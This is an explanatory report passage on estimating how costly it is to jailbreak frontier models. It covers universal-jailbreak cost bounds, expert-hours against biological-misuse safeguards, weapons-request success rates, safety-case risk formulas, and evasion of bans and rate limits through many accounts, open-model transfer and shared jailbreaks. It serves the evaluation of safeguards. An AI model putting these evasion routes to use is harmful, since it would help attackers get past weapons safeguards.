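| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |

The expert's variants were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $58 and $278 are the total spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tries variants one at a time and stops at the first confirmed success. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of $24, but the one-at-a-time estimate is $206 if the attacker screens variants cheaply first and $954 if not. The models ranked the same at every setting the team tried, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar figures.

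### Where the $14,000 comes from

The exact figure is $14,200, and the calculation has three parts:

1. **Attempts per variant.** The attacker tests a variant on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. Confirming that a survivor works on 75% of requests takes 103 attempts in all, at a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a variant and an 80% chance of recognising one that works on 85%.
2. **Variants per success.** This is normally the number of variants divided by a weighted count of the universal ones. With no successes, the team replaces that count with −ln 0.05, or about 3. This is the usual binomial bound after 1,000 clean tests: with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of the pool works, so the attacker needs at least 334 variants on average.
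3. **Price.** The product of these numbers is multiplied by the price of one attempt. A further factor raises the cost if the successful variants are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten different tricks.

The published bound of $14,200 works out to about $43 for each of the 334 variants, or 41 cents per attempt if every variant gets all 103 attempts. A sensible attacker would screen the variants first, and at 41 cents an attempt, screening all of them on 8 requests each would cost only about $1,100. In the domains where random search found a jailbreak, screening cuts the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 by a factor of between 4.6 and 7. But the published bound is the same with or without screening, and the same for every model and domain with no successes, although the models' prices differ. It therefore looks like a common ceiling rather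 than a separate estimate for each model.

The $14,200 bound is also on the average cost, so some attackers will succeed for less, although Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much. If exactly 0.3% of variants work, an attacker who can afford only a tenth of the average cost still has about a 10% chance of finding one that works.

Errors by the automated judge could raise the apparent cost too. On 600 responses that people also labeled, the judge missed 24% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% on average and fail stage 3. The judge probably misses fewer answers from the strongest jailbreaks, since ten of the expert's variants passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, its misses may help explain why random search found no universal biology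 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They are less likely to explain the clean results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because people who checked 200 random responses from earlier Claude and GPT models found no real jailbreaks.

### Attacks that respond to the target

Timm and colleagues excluded what they call dynamic attacks, which repeatedly change a prompt in response to the target's behaviour, because running such a search for every variant and request would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

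The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models with no successes. The $14,200 figure applies to an attacker who draws random variants from FAR.AI's pool and never learns from a refusal, so it is not a lower limit for an adaptive attacker. UK AISI's automated attack on deployed classifiers, one of the excluded methods, cost at most $330 per defence, not counting development time and bans.

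If we treat the expert's 500 failures as random draws from that expert's repertoire, the same calculation gives at least 167 variants per success, or about $7,100 at $43 each. This somewhat broader claim covers a skilled person who combines known techniques without adapting them to the target.

The true cost could be higher than any of these figures for an attacker who has to build the tools first. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety" and that the dollar figures aren't market prices. A result of $58 is much more informative than a clean result because it shows that a cheap attack exists.

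### Hours of expert work

Effort can also be measured in working time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. But the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

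This is good evidence that a developer can make attacks much harder. The improvement seems to come more from investment in safeguards than from smarter models. In data from a public attack contest, a standard measure of capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

However, the 40-fold rise isn't typical of all models or topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes one model that the Institute's team broke in about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. A certificate that gives a number of hours therefore has to name the topic as well as the model.

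Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking, and the Institute's own attackers have become more sophisticated as defences improved. Since the attacks succeeded, the times are also upper limits on how long a comparable expert would need. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer, but it doesn't give a figure.

### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes attack success rates per attempt. These are the rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for three models it reported on in November 2026:

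| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A rate can be converted into effort. At 2.9%, an attacker needs about 34 attempts on average for one success. In a campaign of 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.029)^50 ≈ 77%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so an attacker who learns from refusals could do better. If only half of all requests can be jailbroken, each with a 5.8% chance per attempt, the figure for a randomly chosen request falls to 47%.

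Results from Gray Swan's public contests show how unequal attackers' chances can be. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 1,200 would almost certainly succeed at least once, yet only 1,179 people ever did. Many of the others may have made just a few attempts. But someone who made 50 would have had a 76% chance of at least one success, so differences in skill probably matter as well.

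The rates can also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' scores on the same biology prompts were stable over a month, but the share of harmless prompts that one model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

A success in Gray Swan's tests is also a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak, which has to work on most requests in a domain. How useful a single success is depends on how many answers the attacker needs.

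### Effort in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's inability to help with serious harm from those that rely on safeguards. Attackers' effort matters in the second kind, where the model is capable of helping and only the safeguards prevent it from doing so.

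Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could turn effort into an estimate of harm. They define the novices they consider as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a $14,200 lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak, even if true, would not rule out a novice being able to afford one.

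The expected harm per year is

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change p(t) by slowing attackers down. If an attacker makes Q requests per day to an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards for those r requests.

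For example, suppose a weapon project needs 60 answers, the attacker can use two per day, and a finished project succeeds 20% of the time. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days. If there are ten attempts per year and half last that long, there is one successful attack per year on average. If safeguards add 45 days and only 10% of attempts last the full 75 days, the average falls to 0.2 successful attacks per year.

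This result depends on the attacker having to work for each answer. If seven days of searching produces a universal jailbreak, the project takes 37 days. If 45% of attempts last that long, the average goes back up to 0.9 per year. By the same reasoning, seven hours of expert work is a small obstacle to someone who has the expert's skills and plans to spend a month on a weapon.

Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that attackers would cause without the model. The safety case succeeds if the remaining harm is below a threshold chosen in advance.

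### Measured and assumed inputs

Tests can supply only some of the numbers in this calculation:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time to get past safeguards, E(r) | Measured with a red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to bans | Measured with a separate red team, plus expert judgement about illegal methods |
| Success with an unguarded model, and requests per day | Expert estimates based on capability tests |
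| Success without the model | Expert estimate |
| Number of attempts, time attackers invest, damage per success | Expert estimates |
| Developer's response time | Set at one month, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary |

The estimated inputs matter as much as the measured ones. If experts estimate ten attempts per year and there are actually 100, the true risk is ten times the estimate, however carefully the red team worked. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right if the developer publishes the estimates, because critics can then replace the numbers they doubt.

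Even E(r) requires assuming that the red team is at least as good as the novices. Clymer and colleagues make this more plausible by hiring experienced attackers, paying them for successes, and giving them the same access to published and black-market jailbreaks that real attackers have. They also let the red team choose the easiest requests first, which a real attacker often couldn't do.

The developer's response time matters because a universal jailbreak can appear after release. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk crossed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so a developer who responds within one month would be in time. This delay depends on the assumptions that an attack takes at least two weeks of work, and often months, and that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the developer probably couldn't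 respond quickly enough to prevent harms that need only a few answers.

### Bans, rate limits and many accounts

An operator can make a search harder by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker sends random variants to the example monitor, which misses one in 1,000, and the operator bans an account after ten blocked prompts. The attacker then has about a 1% chance of succeeding with any one account before it is banned.

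Suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has a 0.001 chance of success and each account is banned after 10 attempts. An attacker with k accounts then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(10k), which is 95% for 300 accounts. An attacker who can keep opening new accounts after each ban needs about 100 on average. These cost about $200 in total at $2 per account, or about $10,000 if identity checks raise the price to $100. A certifier who relies on bans therefore has to know the price of a new account.

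Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the delay from account bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells the red team when it would have been banned and adds time to its score instead of banning it. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks, which shows how much time to add for each ban. If an attack triggers 15 bans and a new account takes two days to obtain, the bans add 30 days. This example is hypothetical, so it doesn't measure the delay for attackers with many accounts.

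Identity checks also expose the attacker to the risk of being identified. If each false account has a 5% chance of leading investigators to its owner, someone who opens 100 has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. This risk might deter more people than the price of the accounts does.

Rate limits have the same weakness as bans. UK AISI's search against one defence needed 660,000 queries. At a limit of 100 queries per day, a search of that size would take one account 18 years, but a thousand accounts could finish it in a week.

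To limit the whole campaign, an operator has to recognise that the accounts belong together, for example because they send similar prompts or share payment details. If the operator can stop a campaign after 300 attempts across all its accounts, the campaign's chance of success against the example monitor is at most 26%. However, attackers can vary their prompts and payment methods, and thousands of innocent users may send similar prompts because they use the same app. To test whether the operator can link accounts, a certifier would need a red team that controls many of them.

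None of these measures limits attempts on another system. An attacker can search for a jailbreak on a downloaded model, where nobody can ban them, and send only the finished prompt to the target. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open models that also worked on leading systems. The transfer rate was 7% in the earlier test of a layered defence, so transfer is far from certain, but an attacker loses very little when it fails.

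### How long a cost bound lasts

A bound in dollars or hours can become outdated even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. Seven hours of expert work costs $1,400 at $200 an hour. If an AI agent can do the same work, the attacker pays for computing instead and can run many searches at once. CyberScoop's September 2026 report describes attackers' models trained by reinforcement learning. It seems clear that such attackers are reducing costs, but there is little public evidence on how quickly.

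A certifier can make the claim stay valid longer by giving the number of attempts as well as the price. Cheaper computing doesn't change the 334 variants behind FAR.AI's bound, but a better search method would make that number irrelevant, so the bound still needs regular retesting. Contests are one way to do this. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for new attacks on leading models.

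Sharing a jailbreak reduces the cost even faster. If one person spends $14,200 on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the search costs $14.20 per user. If the finder posts it for free, the next attacker pays nothing for the search. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changes. Attackers with little skill succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain tested.

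A certifier should therefore report the cost of finding a jailbreak separately from the cost of using it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating system that would help. The system grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

When attackers share jailbreaks, developers can respond by fixing them quickly. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer pays people to report jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains the safeguards every 24 hours. Each fix forces attackers to search again if the new safeguards also stop close variants of the old jailbreak. The developer can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies keeps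 working.
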